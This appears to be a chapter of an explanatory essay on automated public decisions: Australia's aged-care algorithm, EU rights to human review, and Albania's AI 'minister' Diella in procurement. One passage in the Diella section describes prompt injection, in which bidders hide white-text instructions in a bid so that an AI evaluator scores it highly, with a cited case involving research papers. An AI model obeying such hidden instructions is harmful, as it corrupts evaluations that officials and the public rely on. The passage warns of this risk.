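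These percentages don't measure the tool's error rate. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have had a bad result, so the rate among everyone assessed could be much lower. It could also be higher than the number of successful reviews suggests, because many frail people never ask for one, and a reviewer who applies the same formula may uphold a result that a clinician would call wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These are enough to justify an investigation, but they don't show how common the problem is. Providers earn more when their clients receive more funding, although this doesn't make the examples false.

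The Inspector-General objects to relying on complaints at all, because this puts the burden on older people, some of whom are too ill, too confused or too afraid of officials to use the process. As with Robodebt, the person with the least time and knowledge had to find the mistake and prove it.

Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, has compared the aged-care system to Robodebt. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) records that in February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care". The comparison is fair on secrecy and the difficulty of correcting mistakes, but unfair on the most serious point, legality, since no court or inquiry has found the aged-care rules unlawful. A trained person also assesses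 every aged-care applicant, whereas Robodebt often relied only on a mismatch between two databases.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the government's response

The Ombudsman began an investigation in April 2026. In June the government allowed delegates to send a completed assessment back to the assessor if they found errors in it. This helps when an answer is wrong, but not when correct answers produce an unsuitable result. On 2 July, according to The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), the Senate passed the bill to restore overrides, which the Greens, the conservative Coalition and Pocock had co-sponsored. Only the governing Labor party voted against it. The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

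The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how answers led to results. The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it.

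The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first was that people subject to automated decisions should have a way to seek review and an explanation in plain language, and that agencies should publish the business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. The second was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions. The department knew about the first recommendation, because an official discussed it by number in an email of 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before the program began. The official noted that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model".

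The official and the Ombudsman used the phrase in different senses. An expert who has the regression equations can work out exactly why a person got level 3, but a family can't do this without the equations, however simple they are. As with COMPAS, the secrecy was a choice. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year after it started using the algorithm under the new program. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outsiders would be able to reproduce people's results from the published information.

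The investigation provides strong evidence that the department ran the system badly and gave people too few ways to challenge it. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so it is not evidence that the tool is less accurate than the assessors it constrains. However, the Ombudsman pointed out that the department had relied on trials and consultations that involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

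The main recommendation was a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. In July, Rae had proposed letting delegates refer cases to the head of the department, who could then use discretion. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

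Sending every exception to one office lets the same few people treat similar cases alike, which meets much of the objection about consistency. But it also causes delay, and the officials who decide will not have met the applicant and work for the department that has to stay within the budget. Whether this route helps the woman whose daughter is moving overseas will depend largely on what counts as exceptional. It could help her if the test is that the form could not record something important, but it probably won't if the test requires a rare disease or an emergency.

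The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The review would be most useful if it measured what nobody has measured so far. Several experienced assessors could each judge the same sample of people without seeing the tool's result, to show how much they disagree with each other and with the tool. The reviewers could also compare people just above a cut-off with people just below it. The two groups have nearly the same needs but different funding, so if those below the cut-off go into hospital or residential care more often, the lower funding level is probably too low. The ban on overrides makes this comparison easier because assessors have not been able to move the neediest people above the cut-off.

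## Credit scores and Europe's right to a human decision

Older Australians cannot insist that a person set their home-care funding. People in the EU have had something closer to a right to a human decision since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. The leading case on this right began with a refused loan in Germany.

According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a private company that sells credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the data it had used and the weight of each item as trade secrets. It added that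 it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

This left OQ with no way to get an explanation. The lender, which had made the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA said it had not made any decision.

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The CJEU treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

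- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So the "right to a human decision" is often a right to ask for a human after an automated decision, which is the fourth level on the ladder in the bank example.

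The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let a bank avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. SCHUFA had a stronger argument, because the lender was a separate company. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, explain that the credit agency is then responsible for complying.

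The Court was right about who had real authority over OQ's loan. But its test awkwardly treats the same score as a decision when one bank follows it almost every time and as only information when another bank weighs it against payslips. SCHUFA may not know how a given bank uses its scores. The Court also gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as a decision.

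All three exceptions remain after the ruling, so a lawyer at the privacy campaign group noyb was too optimistic in calling automatic refusals based on incomprehensible scores "a thing of the past" (noyb, *CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs*). The CJEU also left the German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use a score but does not cover how an agency produces one.

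### What a company must explain

In the CJEU's next important case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing and told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment the agency had made.

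An expert appointed by that court thought CK should receive the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of scores it had produced for other people over a year. The CJEU instead ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the agency had "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

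The invented loan score described earlier can illustrate such an explanation. It gave an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments a 35 percent risk of failing to repay. If the bank lends to anyone below 25 percent, it could tell her that with one missed payment her risk would have been 21 percent and she would have got the loan. It could also tell her that she would have barely qualified if her debts had been half as large.

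Both statements are true, and either would help her notice if the bank had wrongly recorded a payment as missed. However, the bank chooses which one to send. Neither explains why a missed payment should add 0.7 to the score, or whether it should count at all if she was in hospital that month.

A company can no longer refuse to disclose information simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is better than letting the company decide, but it takes time. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to have that ruling enforced.

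### The law at the end of 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU data rules. The new text would have listed the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a person's right to avoid them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, criticised this as a move away from a general ban. But the exceptions would have stayed much the same, so the new wording might have made little difference.

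The Commission's other change to Article 22 matters more. It would let a company use the exception for automated decisions "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. A loan officer can decide almost any loan application, so on a strict reading of the present text, automation is hardly ever necessary. Under the Commission's change, automated loan decisions could routinely qualify for the exception, and applicants would mostly have to rely on their right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

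National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change and accepted much of the second. By March 2026 a draft had dropped the new structure for Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition with limited exemptions and put the point about contracts into a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation. The Council's May draft (2026) also kept the wording of a right.

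The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. The two sides then have to negotiate, so the original Article 22 still applies.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The developer must build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its results. The lender must assign staff with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. Unlike Article 22, these duties also cover systems that only advise a human.

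The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that Parliament and the governments agreed in May to delay it, and Digital Policy Alert records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. A company may now automate most of its significant decisions about people without showing that automation is necessary or that the person consented. It must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful"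 involvement, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

The two systems differ less on bank loans than they appear to, because a refused applicant in either Dublin or Belfast can ask for a person to review the decision. They differ more when the company has neither a contract with the person nor their consent.

### Reasons for wanting a person

One argument for such a right is that people should be heard before someone makes a serious decision about them. The nurse may want to explain that she missed two payments because she was in hospital. The bank might learn something useful, and even if it still refuses her, somebody has considered her side. But a hearing is only useful if the listener has the power to change the result, which a call-centre worker who can only read the score back to her does not.

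Another argument is that people should be treated as individuals. SCHUFA's method, as the CJEU describes it, assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. Suppose a bank earns €800 when a borrower repays an €8,000 loan and loses €4,000 on average when she does not. It breaks even at a risk p where

800(1 − p) = 4,000p, so p = 1/6, or about 17 percent.

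If the program puts the nurse in a group with a 25 percent risk of default, the bank would lose an average of €400 on each loan to that group. So the bank refuses everyone in the group, although three out of four would have repaid.

That is hard on the three applicants. But a loan officer who interviews them also judges them by how closely they resemble past customers. She treats the nurse as an individual, in a way that helps the nurse, only if she learns something missing from the program's data. So the argument supports giving people a chance to add facts more than it supports having a human weigh the facts already on the form, because formulas usually weigh those better.

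People also want someone to be accountable for the decision. An applicant can ask a loan officer for her reasons, and the bank can discipline or dismiss her, which it can't do to a program. However, the accountable person doesn't have to be the one who made the decision. A bank could make a senior manager responsible for every result its program produces, and that manager could do more about a faulty program than a junior officer could.

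Joseph Weizenbaum's argument would still apply if the machine were better on every measure. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he accepted that computers might reach correct decisions in court cases or psychiatry, but he thought nobody should give them such work because they would decide on grounds that no human being should accept. People understand each other partly because they have bodies, grow up in families and know that they will die, and he thought a machine's intelligence would always be alien to these concerns. He objected most to replacing people in work that calls for respect, understanding and love.

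John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. Weizenbaum also said little about one drawback of his view. If a program would jail fewer people who would have returned to court, keeping the human judge leaves some defendants in jail for a principle they may not share. His argument seems most convincing where the decision is partly a message from one person to another, as when a judge condemns a crime or shows mercy. The argument is hard to extend to a car loan, where most applicants want the money and do not expect the bank to understand them.

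### Huq's alternative: a right to a good machine

In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered whether human decisions are more accurate than algorithmic ones, better reasoned or more tailored to the individual, and whether they give people a better chance to take part and receive reasons. He concluded that none of these possible advantages justifies a general right to a human decision. People also make biased and inconsistent decisions, and they often cannot say what influenced them.

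Huq proposed a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is calibrated if the predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 borrowers given a 20 percent risk of default fail to repay. Huq's right also covers fair procedure, privacy and equality. Its main advantage is that one correction can help everyone affected. If a court finds that a program overestimates the risk of people who have recently moved house, the court can order a correction that helps all of them, including those who never complained, whereas a human reviewer would help only the applicants whose cases she reviewed.

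The bail research gives Huq some support, since most judges in one large city made worse decisions when they departed from the score. But a well-calibrated score can still be useless. If 100 out of 1,000 applicants would fail to repay, a program that gives everyone a 10 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a lender choose between them. The dispute over COMPAS showed that a score can also be equally reliable for two groups and still wrongly label far more people in one of them.

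Huq's right would also often leave errors in one person's file uncorrected. If the agency has mixed up the nurse with a debtor of the same name, its scores may still be accurate across a million people, so she needs someone to look at her file. An individual would also struggle to prove that a program is miscalibrated, because that takes the records of thousands of other borrowers. In practice, a regulator or a consumer group would have to bring the case. It seems better to have both rights, with human review for errors in one person's file and audits for errors in the program.

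### Whether people can do the checking

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, doubts that human review does what lawmakers expect. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without a human, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm, and some required oversight to be "meaningful". All of them relied on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green reviewed the experiments and found that people mostly can't, even when they have training or an explanation of the result. He also concluded that oversight rules can do harm, because the promise that a human will catch mistakes makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system.

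Checking a fairly good system is difficult. Suppose a program decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 60 percent of the mistakes, and wrongly changes 10 percent of the correct decisions. She removes 30 errors and adds 95, so the total rises from 50 to 115. To reduce the total, she would have to wrongly change fewer than about 3 percent of the correct decisions.

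Now suppose she looks only at the 100 applicants who complain, and that 30 of them are right. With the same abilities she fixes 18 decisions and spoils 7, so the total number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 39. She does better because mistakes are more common among these files. This favours review on request, which Article 22 guarantees, over requiring a human to approve every file. But the advantage depends on people with good grounds being more likely to complain than others, and review on request does nothing for those who don't complain, a problem that also came up with the Australian reviews.

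Green's evidence mostly concerns people who see the algorithm's answer and then decide whether to follow it, so it doesn't show that every kind of oversight fails. A reviewer who phones the applicant and learns that a debt was not hers is doing a different job from one who only judges whether a risk score seems too high.

A reviewer who can't prevent mistakes may still be blamed for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

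In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

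Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that nearly always drove correctly, a task people do badly, and had previously cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A loan officer who has ninety refusals to approve before five o'clock is in a similar position. If the program turns out to discriminate, the bank can shift blame to her because she signed every refusal.

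This is a problem for the argument that a human decision gives people someone who answers for it, because the person named may have been unable to prevent the mistake. A rule that requires human oversight should therefore also require that the overseer has the time, information and power to change results, and the company should remain liable either way.

### Making institutions justify the system first

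Green would put the burden on institutions before a system is in use, rather than on individual reviewers after each decision. A government agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to produce evidence that people can do the oversight it plans. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

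This would have caught some of the failures described earlier. Robodebt's officials had legal advice that income averaging was probably unlawful, and they would have had to defend it in public before sending any letters.

The proposal also has difficulties. The agency that wants the system writes the case for it, and few members of the public will read a technical appendix. A majority may also approve a program whose errors affect other people. Good evidence on oversight is slow to collect. The randomised trial of bail scores in Wisconsin enrolled defendants for two and a half years and still did not settle whether the score alone would have done better. A company may replace its software several times in that period.

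Delay also harms people, because the existing human system continues without having to meet the same standard of proof. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8 percent of 10,000 applicants a year and a program would wrongly refuse 5 percent. Each year spent justifying the program would then leave 300 more people without a benefit they should have had. An agency could reduce this problem by measuring its current decisions against the same standard and by starting with a small trial that it can stop.

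Green was writing about governments, and a bank has no electorate to consult. The AI Act partly matches his proposal by requiring lenders to assess how a high-risk credit scoring system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must also describe how humans will oversee the system and notify a public authority of the results, but they do not have to show that their loan officers can spot the system's mistakes.

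## Albania's AI minister for public contracts

A government that needs a road or a computer system usually holds a tender. It publishes what it wants and how it will choose, companies submit bids, and officials pick a winner. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised to rid this process of corruption by giving an AI system called Diella the title of minister and the job of overseeing tenders. Green would have wanted the government to justify such a system publicly before adopting it. Rama announced the minister first, and fourteen months later his government was only about to start building the new procurement software.

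### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. According to *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026), 95 percent of services are available digitally. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed the chatbot with Microsoft. The agency reports directly to Rama, according to the journalist Nicole Anliker.

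On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, in charge of overseeing public procurement (EUISS, 2025). He said it could make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption" (Euronews, 2025).

President Bajram Begaj approved a 16-member cabinet by decree on 15 September, and Diella was not in it. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no basis in the constitution, under which a minister is a physical person who answers to citizens.

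The decree arguably avoids this objection because it gives Diella no office. In law, Prime Minister Rama seems to be responsible for a piece of software. If so, the title of minister transfers no power, and anyone the software harms has to hold Rama to account.

Three days later Rama showed parliament a video in which the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members, who dispute the legitimacy of that year's election, banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

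By mid-October the government had given no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people who supervised it. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called Diella "just a chatbot". When Shehu (2026) spoke to him again in February for *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, he still knew of no public evidence that Diella made decisions on its own. That month Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai. Meanwhile, the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for €1 million, saying she had licensed her face and voice for a chatbot on e-Albania, not for a minister. The government says her claim has no basis.

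### The investigation of the agency

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, have pursued senior politicians over the kind of offence Diella was supposed to prevent. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) reports that they indicted the deputy prime minister in October 2025, alleging that she had manipulated procurement for a €190 million tunnel project.

In December a court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. The alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. A court has ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology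 entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Tirana Times reports that companies that won AKSHI's contracts made very high profits, which is consistent with overpricing but doesn't prove it.

These are allegations, and in August 2026 prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the accused in the AKSHI case. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The High Court has since replaced the former director's house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a duty to report to the police twice a month. The former director was still under investigation on 17 November, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

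### The procurement model of November 2026

On the same day, Rama presented a new model in which a specialised body plans and runs tenders for ministries. The government's Media and Information Agency published his speech as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. In it he said Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. Companies would no longer have to collect certificates, because Diella would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers. He also said the government was ready to begin building the electronic system for this model.

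The timetable is unclear. According to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), from October, the economy minister said AI would enter procurement within the autumn. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the same minister's target as the autumn of the following year.

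Rama said that people would still make the decisions. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reports that losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand, page by page, and that a second avatar, Gjoni, will soon handle some procurement work. Diella would formally only advise, which is the second level on the ladder in the bank example, but it could gain real authority because it would help shape the specification, the price limit and the evaluation before an official chooses.

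### The argument from incorruptibility

Rama said "We are a country of cousins", according to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a *New York Times* report. He meant that fairness is difficult where everyone is related to someone. An official who scores a bid may have grown up with the bidder or owe his job to the bidder's uncle. A program has no relatives to favour or protect, and it gains nothing from a bribe. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* adds that standardised processes limit patronage and individual discretion. A program can also store every bid and score, so that an auditor can repeat the evaluation later.

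The argument can succeed even if some corruption remains. Suppose each tender passes through five officials, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If a program replaces three of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent.

But the same program handles every tender, so someone who controls it could rig any of them. If the probability of that is s, the total risk to a tender becomes

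s + (1 − s) × 0.0975.

This is lower than the original 23 percent only if s is below about 14 percent, so the case for Diella depends heavily on who controls it.

### Who sets the criteria and who can change the system

Corruption often happens before anyone scores a bid. Suppose a ministry wants to buy ambulances. Firm A asks for €10 million and gets 90 out of 100 for quality, while firm B asks for €8 million and gets 70. The ministry gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the others proportionally fewer, so B gets 100 and A gets 80. If price counts for 60 percent of the total, B wins by 88 points to 84, but if it counts for 40 percent, A wins by 86 to 82. An official who knows roughly what each firm will offer can therefore choose the winner by choosing the weights, even if a program then scores every bid correctly.

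The same official could also require bidders to have delivered 30 ambulances to a Balkan hospital in the past two years, knowing that only one firm has. Diella would then have one eligible bid to evaluate.

Rama could reply that Diella will oversee the specifications too. This might help, since a program can compare a new specification with thousands of old ones and flag conditions that only one company meets. But somebody has to decide what counts as suspicious. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes a study of Peru's system for assessing household poverty. The study argues that AI can change how a government defines a problem as well as how it deals with one. In Albania, a program that judges companies on data from 40 registers could favour firms with long records over capable new ones, without anyone having chosen that policy.

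AKSHI runs Diella, e-Albania and the public databases, and it answers to the prime minister. Someone with the right access could change the scoring or alter a rival company's tax record. A *New York Times* article reprinted by Alfa Press raises the question of whether someone could program Diella to ignore evidence of corruption. Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on corruption at King's College London, replied that "only time will tell", and pointed out that the government has not interfered in the investigation of the agency. The government deserves credit for that, but it doesn't show who can edit the program or whether anyone would notice a change.

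Even if nobody can bribe Diella, bidders may be able to influence it without access to the system. If it uses a language model to read bids, a company can hide an instruction in its bid, for example in white text on a white page, telling the model to score the bid highly. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found similar hidden instructions in 17 research papers, apparently aimed at reviewers who used AI. Developers can screen for such instructions, but the system may still be easy to fool.

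Leaving the final decision to people also makes it harder to keep the promise of tenders wholly free of corruption. Bidders can still bribe an official who has the power to reject Diella's evaluation, and without that power the official wouldn't really be making the decision. The government could reduce the problem by publishing Diella's ranking beside the official's choice and requiring the official to explain any difference publicly in writing.

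Rama's offer to let losing bidders inspect the process would help in a similar way, provided they get the scores and criteria and are not afraid to complain. If the suspected kidnapping took place, at least one bidder had good reason to fear complaining.

### What is known about the effect on tenders

In his November speech, Rama cited figures to show that Albanian procurement has improved. Tenders without open competition fell from 31 percent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. In 2025, 23 percent of contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 percent in the EU. These are good signs, although a tender with four bidders can still be rigged if three have agreed to lose. The figures aren't evidence about Diella, however, because most of the fall presumably happened before it existed, and Rama did not credit it with any of the results.

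Koha reports that experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations found that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. The analysis appears to be *Albania’s EU Accession Sprint* (Zweers, Bechev and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from a visit to Tirana on 5–7 October 2025, according to Clingendael, the Dutch institute that first published it. Diella had then been a minister for less than four weeks, too short a time for anyone to measure an effect on tenders. Later that month, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions.

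Andreas Schieder, the European Parliament's rapporteur on Albania, made a more careful case for the project, telling Euronews that Diella was about "changing the perception" of public procurement. A better reputation could attract honest companies that had stopped bidding, but it could also lead people to trust tenders that are no less corrupt than before.

The government could test Diella by using it for a random half of similar tenders and comparing the two halves on the number of bidders, the price paid relative to independent estimates, and the share of complaints that succeed. Brojka's *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026), a brief for the European Movement in Albania, concludes that the country's plans are more ambitious than its legal, institutional and technical foundations can support, which seems right on the present evidence.

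### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Suppose Diella eventually identifies the best bid more often than any official. It would then be an epistemic authority on bids, but it would not automatically have practical authority. The philosopher David Estlund examines the same gap in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he considers an argument for rule by the wise:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on who makes them.
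2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. Those who know better should therefore have authority over the rest.

Estlund grants the first two steps but rejects the third. A person can tell an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. They may suspect that a supposedly expert group has undetected biases.

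This objection fits Albania well. Opposition politicians who doubt that the last election was fair can hardly be expected to take the prime minister's word that software run by his own agency is neutral. Their distrust of the software would be reasonable even if it were excellent.

However, nobody elects the officials who evaluate bids either. They have authority because parliament passed a procurement law and a ministry appointed them under it. Parliament could presumably authorise a program to score bids in the same way. Estlund's argument would not rule that out, because it is only an objection to treating the program's accuracy as a substitute for authorisation.

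John Danaher applied Estlund's reasoning to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He distinguished hiddenness, where people don't know that someone is collecting and using their data, from opacity, where they can't understand how a system reaches its results, and focused on opacity. He argued that legitimate public decisions should allow people to take part in them and understand them. Algorithms may give better results while making both harder, so decisions could improve but become less legitimate. This overlaps with what later writers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit.

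Danaher considered two responses. Resistance means keeping algorithms out of public decisions. He thought this was unlikely to succeed and might require people to give up too many real benefits. Accommodation means accepting the algorithms and finding ways for people to keep up with them. Reviewers could check the systems, technology could improve people's thinking, citizens could monitor those in power, or individuals could work in partnership with algorithms. Danaher doubted that any of these would restore enough understanding, because the best systems may be too complex to review, and a person who can't follow an algorithm's reasoning contributes little to a partnership. He concluded that neither response was likely to work without risking other things people value.

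Danaher's pessimism seems excessive for procurement. The ambulance formula has two weights, and any losing bidder can check it with a calculator. A ministry could require every final score to come from a published formula and use a language model only to find relevant passages in the bids. That would probably sacrifice some accuracy, but people could still understand the part that decides the contract. Danaher's worry applies much more strongly if a model reads 400 pages and ranks the bids directly.

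### Who is owed an explanation

Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that governing power is permissible only if those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to tell that both conditions hold. They can't tell if the people in charge cannot explain how they make decisions, including how their software works. On this view, those in charge owe an explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person the decision went against.

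If all the companies bidding for public contracts secretly agree to take turns winning, no loser will complain, and taxpayers will pay the inflated price. An explanation sent only to the bidders would not reach the taxpayers, who have a reason to object. Lazar's view implies that the government should have published details of Diella's data and supervision before giving it any role. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that the government had promised auditable decisions but had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

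Defenders of AI can reply that officials are opaque too. An evaluator who favours his cousin will write that the cousin's bid showed greater technical maturity, and nobody can observe his real reason directly. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than they apply to people. This complaint is fair when critics demand complete explanations. But courts can question an official under oath, prosecutors can read his messages, and he can go to prison. Those methods also work on the people who run Diella, as the AKSHI investigation illustrates, and they would work better if the law required a full log of who changed the software and when.

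Another reply is that legitimacy also depends on results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the people's participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. If rigging adds 20 percent to the price of ambulances, a fleet that could have had 60 vehicles has 50, and patients wait longer. It would be odd to call the corrupt procedure more legitimate because humans ran it. Estlund partly agrees, since he thinks some of democracy's authority comes from doing better than a random choice would. So good results could strengthen the case for an authorised and understandable system. Diella has no results on tenders, so this argument can't support it yet.

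### AI inside bureaucracies

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues that government agencies will survive very powerful AI and may even grow. He describes bureaucracy as society's way of perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering at scale. AI could improve each of these and make agencies easier to scrutinise.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) replied that Caputo had described what agencies can do but left out what their officials want. His example is rulemaking by American agencies, which must publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, which suggested that the sender knew the subject and had something at stake. AI can now produce such comments with little effort from the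 sender. Even before generative AI was available, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments that one agency received on its 2017 repeal of internet rules were fabricated. If officials respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge will stop writing them.

Broughel also doubts that an agency's published reasons are always its real ones. AI could therefore help officials better justify decisions they have already made for other reasons. In the ambulance example, an official who wants firm A to win could ask a language model for ten pages on why quality should count for 60 percent, and the file would look more thorough than an honest one.

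Caputo accepted much of this in a note published with the reply, including that legal reforms are probably necessary. He added that Congress, the courts and the public could themselves use AI to check agencies, which seems the most promising idea in the exchange for a country like Albania. In Ukraine, Transparency International runs a site called Dozorro where outsiders monitor public tenders and report suspicious ones. This approach doesn't require anyone to trust the government's software, but it needs complete public data and someone with the power to act on what people find. In Albania that is largely the job of the prosecutors at SPAK. According to an EU report that Koha cites, they have had positive results against high-level corruption, while no one has shown comparable results for Diella.

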